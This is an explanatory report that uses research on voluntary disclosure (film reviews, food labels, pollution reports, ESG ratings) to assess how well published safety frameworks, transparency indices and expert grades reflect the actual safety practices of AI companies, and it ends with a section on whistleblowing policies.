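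The timing of the reviews also raises a doubt. Critics' ratings of a withheld film appear by the Monday after it opens, so if missing reviews fully explained the premium, it should shrink from then on. Instead, the premium is somewhat larger for total revenue than for the opening weekend. On the other hand, an early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found a 15% premium in American cinemas but none in foreign markets or DVD sales, where buyers could usually read reviews first. The evidence that audiences are trusting is good but not conclusive.

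The studios' own behaviour is harder to explain. A studio that expected audiences to treat an unreviewed film as average would withhold every below-average film, about half of them. Studios withheld fewer than 12%, and not simply the worst. The 163 films they withheld averaged 21 on the percentile scale, while the 163 lowest-rated films averaged about 6. The early draft estimated that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead, while studios act as though audiences were much more sophisticated.

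Among the films with complete data, the share of cold openings (releases not screened for critics in advance) rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to about 18% in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios were starting to respond to their audiences' limited reasoning. AI companies could do the same. If one company withholds a model report and loses no customers over it, its rivals may conclude that they can withhold theirs too. Companies might then be publishing as much as they do now partly because they fear sceptical readers, and that fear would fade with experience.

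### Labels on salad dressing

American salad dressings are a useful comparison because producers could choose whether to put nutrition information on the bottle until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required all of them to do so. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change.

Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the higher-fat ones didn't. A missing label therefore reliably meant that a dressing wasn't low in fat. But the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Unravelling had started with the lowest-fat dressings and stopped before it reached most of the others, even though labels were cheap and credible. After the law took effect, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales.

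Mathios's results rule out the possibility that shoppers assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing. If they had, mandatory labels could only have improved the reputation of the dressings whose sales fell. But the drop in sales doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. Even if they had correctly estimated the average fat content of all unlabelled dressings, they would have underestimated the fattest ones, and the new labels would still have reduced sales of those products.

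New labels don't always change behaviour. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* compared sales of labelled and unlabelled products while compulsory warning labels were gradually reaching shops. Demand for breakfast cereals with a warning fell, but the results for chocolates and cookies were inconclusive. This fits the idea that a disclosure matters when it surprises people, since shoppers presumably already knew that chocolate was unhealthy. Forcing a company with a poor safety reputation to publish a poor framework may therefore change few minds, while the same document from a company with a good reputation could matter a lot.

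### Good restaurants that don't post their grades

Field evidence also bears on countersignalling, the idea that the best stay silent because silence does them little harm. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, as ordinary disclosure theory predicts. But among A-grade restaurants, those with better inspection results disclosed less than those that had only just earned the grade. Bederson and colleagues concluded that the strongest restaurants were countersignalling, while the weaker As and better Bs used disclosure to stand out.

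Diners can judge a restaurant by its food, its reviews and how clean it looks, so an excellent one may not need the grade. Outsiders have much less independent information about an AI company's internal work, so the Arizona result hardly excuses a company that publishes no safety framework.

### Do companies that disclose more pollute less?

Readers also need to know whether companies that disclose more perform better. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for pollution, because American industrial facilities must report their releases of toxic chemicals to a government database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Facilities supply these figures themselves, but because the reports are mandatory and standardized, researchers can use them to measure performance separately from what companies choose to write about themselves.

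Two well-known studies used this inventory and reached opposite conclusions. *The Relation between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (Patten, 2002) compared the toxic releases of 131 American companies, adjusted for size, with the environmental information in their annual reports. Companies with higher releases disclosed more. This supports legitimacy theory in accounting, which holds that a company whose conduct threatens its reputation writes more about the subject to defend itself.

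Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the Relation between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries. They found that cleaner companies disclosed more, as unravelling theory predicts.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as disclosure. Patten looked at annual reports, where companies also discuss matters such as environmental lawsuits and clean-up costs. Heavy polluters report more of these, partly because securities law requires it. Clarkson and colleagues looked at environmental reports and company websites, which are voluntary. Their index gave most of its points to "hard" disclosures, such as emissions figures, which a careless company would find difficult to imitate. It gave far fewer to "soft" disclosures, which were general statements about vision and commitment.

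A dirty company might write twelve sentences about lawsuits and its concern for nature, while a clean one writes three sentences and publishes its emissions for each of the past five years. A researcher who counts sentences will find that the dirty company discloses more, but one who counts verifiable figures will find that the clean company does.

Patten's sample also covered a wider range of industries than Clarkson and colleagues' did. He controlled for industry, but companies in different industries can face such different pressures that a statistical adjustment may not make them comparable. Clarkson and colleagues compared companies within industries that all face public concern about pollution. This is closer to the comparison outsiders make between AI companies, which all do broadly similar work.

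A later Australian study by the same lead researcher, *Environmental Reporting and Its Relation to Corporate Environmental Performance* (Clarkson, Overell and Chapple, 2011), found that companies with a greater tendency to pollute disclosed more and relied on the more objective and verifiable kinds of disclosure. Hard disclosure is therefore not a reliable sign of a clean company. Heavy polluters may publish hard figures because regulators and campaigners demand them. The relationship between disclosure and performance seems to depend on who is putting pressure on which companies, as well as on the type of statement.

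The amount an AI company publishes about safety is a poor guide to its safety practices. A company might publish a lot because it does a lot of safety work, because its models are especially dangerous, or because it is responding to a scandal. Verifiable details are better evidence than general statements, but even a company that publishes many of them may not be among the safest.

### Disclosing the harmless parts

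A company can also mislead readers with accurate, verifiable figures by choosing which subjects to report. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this selectivity in 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they compared the share of relevant environmental impacts it disclosed with the share of its environmental damage that the disclosed impacts caused.

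Suppose a company has ten kinds of impact. Nine minor ones each cause 4% of its total damage, and the tenth causes the remaining 64%. If the company discloses only the nine minor ones, it covers 90% of its impacts but 36% of its damage. The gap of 54 percentage points is a measure of selective disclosure. A company that disclosed only the large impact would look far less transparent on a simple count, even though its readers would know about 64% of the damage.

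Marquis and colleagues found that more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms. They attribute this to the greater risk that someone will notice what such companies leave out. By that reasoning, the most closely watched AI developers should find it harder to disclose selectively than obscure ones, though they also have more to lose from an unflattering result.

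Their measure depends on an estimate of how much damage each impact does, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI. A model report might describe thirty tests for rude or biased answers and leave out the test for whether the model helps people make a bioweapon. Most readers would consider that a serious omission, but they would disagree about how many of the thirty reported tests it outweighs.

### Why raters of the same company disagree

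Without an outcome measure, one option is to ask experts to rate companies. Investors have long used ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six major rating providers and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

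To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into common categories and separated three sources of disagreement. Scope is the choice of subjects, such as whether a rating includes lobbying. Measurement is the choice of evidence for each subject. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Weight is how much each subject counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

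These results suggest that raters disagree mainly because they measure the same things differently, not because they weight them differently. Two raters who agreed completely on what matters, and how much, would still disagree about many companies. Readers of a ranking often argue about its weights anyway, perhaps because weights are easy to see and change.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others too, as if an overall impression had influenced the separate judgements. If a company scores well on ten subjects in an AI index, those scores may therefore be weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be.

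Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Extra information gives raters more to interpret, and they have no shared standard for interpreting it. Similarly, a new section in a safety framework could lead one reviewer to praise its detail and another to criticise what it permits.

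Ratings are also a poor test of whether transparent companies perform better, because raters rely heavily on company disclosures. If publishing a document raises a company's rating, transparency and ratings will be correlated even if nothing inside the company has changed. Comparing AI companies' transparency with their grades on a safety index would have this problem. AI company rankings also don't always agree, and choosing the one with the most convincing weights won't resolve the disagreement.

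### When policy and daily work come apart

The studies of pollution don't explain why a company would publish a policy it doesn't follow. Fraud is one possible reason, but Meyer and Rowan (1977) described a more ordinary one in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt formal rules and offices partly because governments, customers and professional bodies expect them, and because they make an organisation look legitimate. These structures don't necessarily help with the work, and when they get in its way, the organisation keeps them but carries on its daily work separately. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily conduct decoupling.

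At an AI company, decoupling might begin with a safety committee that large customers and regulators expect to see. The committee meets, keeps minutes and reviews every model. But the release team has a deadline, so it sends the committee the test results after the launch date is fixed. The company can still truthfully publish that a committee reviews each model. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupled organisations also avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith, since an inspection would expose the gap between policy and practice. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a company's willingness to show them its records that they couldn't learn from another policy document.

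The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how little a voluntary pledge can achieve. The American industry association launched it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands. Members promised to follow common principles on safety and the environment, but the association had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members' environmental performance improved no faster than that of non-members, and possibly more slowly.

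Like this programme, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers signed in Seoul are voluntary and have no penalties, so signing them is weak evidence of good practice. SB 53 is different because California can seek a fine from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, though the state must first discover the violation.

Publishing might also improve practice, even at a company that starts with poor practice, but the most famous evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that hygiene scores rose, customers responded to the grades and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader,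 2019) found that the fall in illness didn't hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so admissions were bound to drop afterwards, and they also dropped in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing. Inspection scores may improve without people becoming any safer, and so may an AI company's compliance scores.

### How far this evidence applies to AI companies

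The psychological findings probably carry over best to AI companies. Receivers in the laboratory had a strong incentive to be sceptical and were playing a very simple game, yet many still gave silent senders too much credit. People who read about AI companies have a harder task and get less feedback. Some are professionals, such as regulators and safety researchers, who may be more suspicious than students or filmgoers. But customers provide most of the revenue, so their trust affects whether a company loses money by staying silent.

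The findings on pollution carry over less well, since nobody could repeat those studies on AI companies. The *AI Safety Index* covers only nine companies, so a correlation between disclosure and performance has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. With the 191 companies in Clarkson and colleagues' sample, about 0.14 is enough. A moderately strong relationship, which would be very useful to know about, could easily exist among AI companies without being statistically significant.

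Studying more companies wouldn't show whether disclosure tracks performance without an independent measure of performance. AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, and its most serious risks may leave no trace until a disaster. A company with poor security might go years without a theft, or without noticing one. Tests of released models provide some independent evidence, but they can't show whether a company ignored an employee's warning during development.

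AI companies also change quickly. A chemical plant uses much the same equipment from one year to the next, so researchers can reasonably compare a report with emissions from a slightly different period. An AI company may release several models and rewrite its framework within a year. Evidence that it followed last year's framework is a reason to expect it to follow this year's, but a weaker one if the rules, models and people in charge are all new.

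## Scoring the text of published safety documents

Researchers comparing AI companies have no independent measure of safety performance, so they mostly compare the companies' documents. They use two methods that are easy to confuse. Some count disclosures, crediting a company for each fact it makes public. Others grade a company's policies on how much the company promises and how precisely.

Suppose a company publishes a rule that it will never release a model that could help a beginner kill a million people. A researcher who counts disclosures gives the company a point for publishing its threshold. A researcher who grades content may also give it a good mark, because the rule is definite and allows no exceptions. Neither mark depends on whether a million is a sensible number. A far more protective rule, with a threshold of a hundred deaths, could get the same marks.

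### Counting disclosures

Academics from Stanford, Princeton and MIT produce the best-known count, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, including usage figures and the reporting of misuse.

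Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. Two researchers separately decided whether a company had earned each point. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to the information. Their replies raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into replying.

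A company can earn some points without disclosing the information. If it rents computers from a cloud provider and doesn't know how much energy they used, it gets the point for saying so and naming the provider. The researchers generally also give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly. This is reasonable for a measure of openness, since readers at least learn why the information is missing.

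The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results attract customers, while reports of risks may lead to lawsuits.

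Those incentives don't explain everything, because companies in the same industry made very different choices. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Security is also a weaker excuse than it might seem. Anthropic and Google both cited it to justify withholding other information, yet disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for doing so.

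The index also shows how easily outsiders can miss published information. Six companies didn't submit reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and ran an AI agent on the same task. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed information that they had found on 8. The researchers knew the subject well and spent weeks on the search, so an ordinary reader who finds nothing on a company's website should be cautious about concluding that nothing is there.

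### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (the 2025 paper's abstract truncates 40.69 to 40). The index itself changed over the same period, so we can't conclude from the averages alone that the industry became more open and then less open.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
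| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Researchers' own search | Reports from all the companies | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

In 2024, companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. The public learned more as a result, but the rise doesn't show that companies had become more willing to publish without being asked.

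For 2025, Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could get credit for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same material in both years could therefore have lost points.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. This can't fully explain why scores fell. Mistral, which wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points, but Anthropic also stopped submitting one and lost only 5. Meta submitted a report both times and lost 29.

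DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were also added to the list in 2025, and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so a good part of the apparent fall comes from adding four secretive companies.

Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. A specific withdrawal like this is better evidence of a decline than the change in the average, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose or worded the other indicators.

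### A full score would not mean a safe company

A company could earn all 100 points and still have poor safety practices. Many of the indicators have little to do with safety, such as those on water use, training costs and the languages in the training data. The relevant ones mostly concern whether the company has disclosed something. It can earn a point for disclosing its risk thresholds however high they are, and another for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy however weak it is. It can earn the point for risk evaluation by publishing pre-release tests that found serious dangers, even if it then releases the model.

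Openness can even conflict with safety. A developer earns a point for releasing its model's weights publicly. Outsiders can then study the model much more closely, but they can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

IBM's 95 points, the highest transparency score, are therefore strong evidence that the company is open but much weaker evidence that it is careful. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, found and graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and IBM was not among them. IBM may have less need for a framework than the developers of the most capable models.

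### Grading the promises in safety frameworks

In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks on seven criteria, each marked from A to F, but they didn't apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI developed the approach in much more detail and applied it to all twelve frameworks. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier paper that adapts risk management from older industries to AI.

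The criteria fall into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist and a weight that reflects how important the researchers think it is. They score it on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention it |
| 10% | A minimal reference, with almost no detail |
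| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The four dimensions count equally towards the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to its overall 34%.

One researcher made the initial assessment for three of the dimensions and another for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check the reasoning and ensure that companies were treated consistently. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers who disagree with a score can check the passage and reasoning behind it.

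Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for model reports or research papers. A paper from 2022 might describe a test the company has since abandoned, whereas a framework is supposed to describe a continuing commitment. Leaving out other documents also stops large companies from gaining an advantage by publishing more. The drawback is that a company gets no credit for a test it runs and reports for every model but doesn't mention in its framework.

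| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Cohere | Median of all twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
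| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

These percentages are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a high standard, comparing the frameworks with practices that older industries developed over decades. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that the company does a third of what safety requires or is four times as safe as Cohere.

G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study, which is a reason not to read much into the company's lead over larger developers. The researchers needn't have favoured G42, because a company advised by the people who set the criteria will probably do well on them anyway.

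### How the peer ceiling works

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing provision on every criterion. Suppose there are only two companies and two equally important criteria. One company scores 90% on audits and 10% on thresholds, for an average of 50%. The other scores 25% and 50%, for an average of 37.5%. A company that combined the first company's audit rule with the second's thresholds would score 70%.

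With twelve companies and 65 weighted criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies could improve a great deal by adopting what their competitors already promise. The argument is strongest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median only 20%, because AI companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that other industries have long had. For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is 39%, perhaps because nobody has found good ways to measure some of the risks yet.

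The ceiling is probably somewhat too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A company that develops less capable models can easily promise strict measures that it may never have to carry out. Taking the best of twelve scores also tends to select scores that the researchers set too high by mistake.

### Scoring one clause

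One of the checklist's 65 criteria is that a framework should describe, at least in words, how much risk the company will accept. The company must do this clearly and explicitly for every type of risk it covers. It can give a number, such as a count of deaths, or describe a scenario.

xAI's framework refers to more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This covers misuse, and it is more specific than the checklist requires. But the framework also discusses loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, and xAI sets no tolerance for that. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%, the score for a moderately good answer with important gaps.

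Meta scored 75% without giving a number of deaths, because it describes catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk it covers. One such outcome is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Google DeepMind scored 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither term, and it explicitly sets no standard of acceptable risk for misaligned models.

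A separate criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. No company scored more than 10% on it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

The scores also don't account for how much harm a clause specifies. If xAI had written ten thousand deaths instead of one hundred, its clause would have satisfied the checklist equally well.

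### "May" and "will"

Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will". A firm promise lets outsiders predict what the company will do and check whether it did.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both replaced some firm or specific wording with something looser.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment, only a statement that xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted publications |
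| xAI: contacting law enforcement | It would do so "immediately" | It "may" do so |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) | New tests and revised threat models "will" lead to updates | Updates "may" follow if the company thinks them necessary |
| Google DeepMind: danger threshold for models that speed up AI research | Substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, with doubling as an example | Substantially faster progress than "historical rates" |
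| Google DeepMind: oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

In Grossman's theory of disclosure, a sceptical reader would treat "may" as no promise. SaferAI's researchers give some credit for such wording. OpenAI and G42 each scored 25% for outside checks on their safeguards against misuse, although neither company committed to arranging any. On pausing development, xAI scored 50% for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. OpenAI made a firmer commitment to "halt further development" at critical danger levels, but it also scored 50% because it did not say whether it would withdraw models already in use. A reader who wants to know only what a company has bound itself to do would need to score more strictly than SaferAI does.

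A careful company might use vague words like "may" in its safety policy because it doesn't yet know which safeguards will work. Careful and careless companies alike might also hedge to avoid the penalties under SB 53 for breaking their own rules. So a policy's wording is better evidence of how far outsiders can hold the company to it than of how carefully the company works.

A change from "will" to "may" is more worrying, because the company had previously made the firmer promise. Even then, it might have learned that the original rule was a mistake, or changed the document without changing its practice. An explanation published with the revision would help readers tell these cases apart. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, so readers can evaluate them.

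Some of the most important hedges are conditions that don't use the word "may". Meta's framework applies its strictest threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model might not meet that condition. In the version of its safety policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had created a similar danger without equivalent protection.

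The argument for such clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by holding back a model when an equally dangerous one is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, they can all become less careful without breaking their own rules.

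### Promises, practice and quality

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they might underrate a company that works carefully but documents little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A low score is then a fair criticism of the document, but it doesn't establish how the company works.

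Amazon scored 74% for its security measures against model theft, which it describes over nearly three pages, down to particular encryption standards. xAI scored 0% because it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". A reader has good reason to trust Amazon's security more, since it would be hard to write those pages without having given the subject some thought. But xAI's score reflects the absence of detail in what it published, and doesn't mean that it leaves its models unprotected.

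The other limit is that the criteria test whether a company promises a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could set a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it, or promise an audit and hire an auditor who lacks the expertise. Anthropic scored 75% on outside audits for committing to a review about once a year, even though it limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that Anthropic ran the tests its policy requires, but not that they were the right tests.

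SaferAI's percentages are therefore best read as measures of how complete and precise a company's promises are, which is only part of policy quality.

The scores also go out of date. The 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the scores here are from the earlier published study.

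SaferAI's older ratings are of little use for measuring progress, because its method has changed too. The first edition, in 2024, graded everything the companies had published, but SaferAI later decided to grade only their frameworks. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) describes a rise in Meta's score from 14% to 22% as an improvement. Some of that rise may have come from the change in method, since Meta does better on its framework than in broader rankings.

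### Asking a panel of experts

The *AI Safety Index* covers much more than frameworks. Its latest edition, from Summer 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The indicators draw on model reports, benchmark results, news articles and companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute collected the evidence and gave it to seven independent experts on AI and its governance.

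The experts read the evidence on a company and give it a letter grade for each domain as a whole, rather than points for each indicator. They decide for themselves which indicators matter most, and each expert grades only the domains that fit their expertise. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. It averages the experts' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain averages.

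| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
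| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

The main advantage of a panel is that its members can judge quality. An expert who thinks a company's threshold is far too high can lower the grade, which a researcher following a checklist can't easily do. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. An average of C might mean that everyone gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F.

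Small changes in the letter grades deserve little attention, because a very small change in the reviewers' opinions can lower a grade by one step. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28. A C+ requires 2.3, and the institute evidently rounds scores down.

A stable score can also hide important changes. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and 2.66 a year later. Between the two editions, it withdrew its promise to pause, and the reviewers criticised the withdrawal. Either improvements elsewhere made up for this or the reviewers gave it little weight.

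Disclosure itself affects the grades. Ten of the 37 indicators are in the information-sharing domain, one of which is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. This was also the first time xAI hadn't returned the survey. The institute says there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but a completed survey might have supplied some. xAI has other serious problems in the index, including an F for current harms, so not returning the survey probably explains only part of the fall.

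The current-harms grades depend less on what companies publish, because they draw partly on benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework, each get a C- on current harms, while Meta gets a D- despite ranking above both overall. This shows that the ranking depends on the kind of evidence, not that the Chinese companies are more careful internally.

After coming last in the index, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's approach doesn't suit the way it develops models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection has some force, because users can download and modify Mistral's models, and some controls that a company can apply on its own servers won't work on downloaded models. But it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish a framework or describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities before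 release.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. But the *AI Safety Index* and AI Lab Watch (a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated in September 2025) both put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta.

| Ranking | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Framework text only | 20% | 21% |
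| AI Lab Watch | Work to prevent catastrophic risks | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | Six domains of safety practice and disclosure | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| AI Safety Index, frameworks only | SaferAI's four dimensions, graded by a panel | C | C- |

According to Stelling and colleagues, the rankings differ because they assess different material. Meta's framework gives more detail on how dangerous scenarios might unfold and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the *AI Safety Index* also count model reports and safety research, which helps Google DeepMind's ranking.

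This explains much, but not all, of the difference. The Future of Life Institute graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI had collected, yet its reviewers still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. They could weigh the four dimensions as they liked, and they didn't have to mark down hedged wording as SaferAI does. They also graded later evidence, from after both companies had updated their frameworks. Their opinion of Google DeepMind's other safety work may also have influenced them, as in the "rater effect" that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings.

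SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising a single score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Two or three such changes would bring Google DeepMind level with Meta or put it ahead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp.

A modest change in the weights would have the same effect. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment and lower on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and each of the others for 20%, Google DeepMind would score 21.8% and Meta 21%. Those weights seem reasonable, since risk treatment covers the safeguards that stop a dangerous model from doing harm.

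Comparing percentages from different rubrics is even less useful. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58% in a rapid review of company safety policies, while SaferAI gave it 18%. The two teams graded different documents against different standards, so the 40-point gap doesn't show that Amazon's safety work deteriorated or that either team made a mistake.

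## Whistleblowing policies: public texts against survey answers

The Future of Life Institute scores the transparency and quality of whistleblowing policies separately, so readers can see whether the companies that publish their policies also have better ones.

These policies matter at AI companies because an employee may notice a serious danger that breaks no law. Legal protections mostly cover people who report illegal conduct. The policy analyst Iskander Haykel explains in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that these protections might not easily cover someone who warns of a catastrophic risk. A company's own policy can go further. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, asks staff to report breaches of the law and also anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers or society.

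### Openness and quality as separate scores

The transparency scale has three tiers. Companies in the lowest tier have published nothing about their whistleblowing systems, and those in the middle have published fragments, such as a paragraph in a code of conduct. The top tier requires a full public policy that explains the process. Within that tier, the institute looks for policies that don't depend on internal documents and for figures on how the system performs, such as the share of anonymous reports.

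The quality test has 29 items in five dimensions. The institute took most of the items from international standards and added its own on AI. It scores each item from 0 to 10, giving 0 where it has no information.

| Dimension | Items | Example of a provision |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | Staff can report anonymously and still exchange messages with investigators |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | Non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety reports |
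| Investigation | 5 | The company acknowledges a report within seven days |
| Governance of the system | 5 | An outside body regularly audits it |
| AI-specific provisions | 4 | Staff can safely report breaches of the safety framework |

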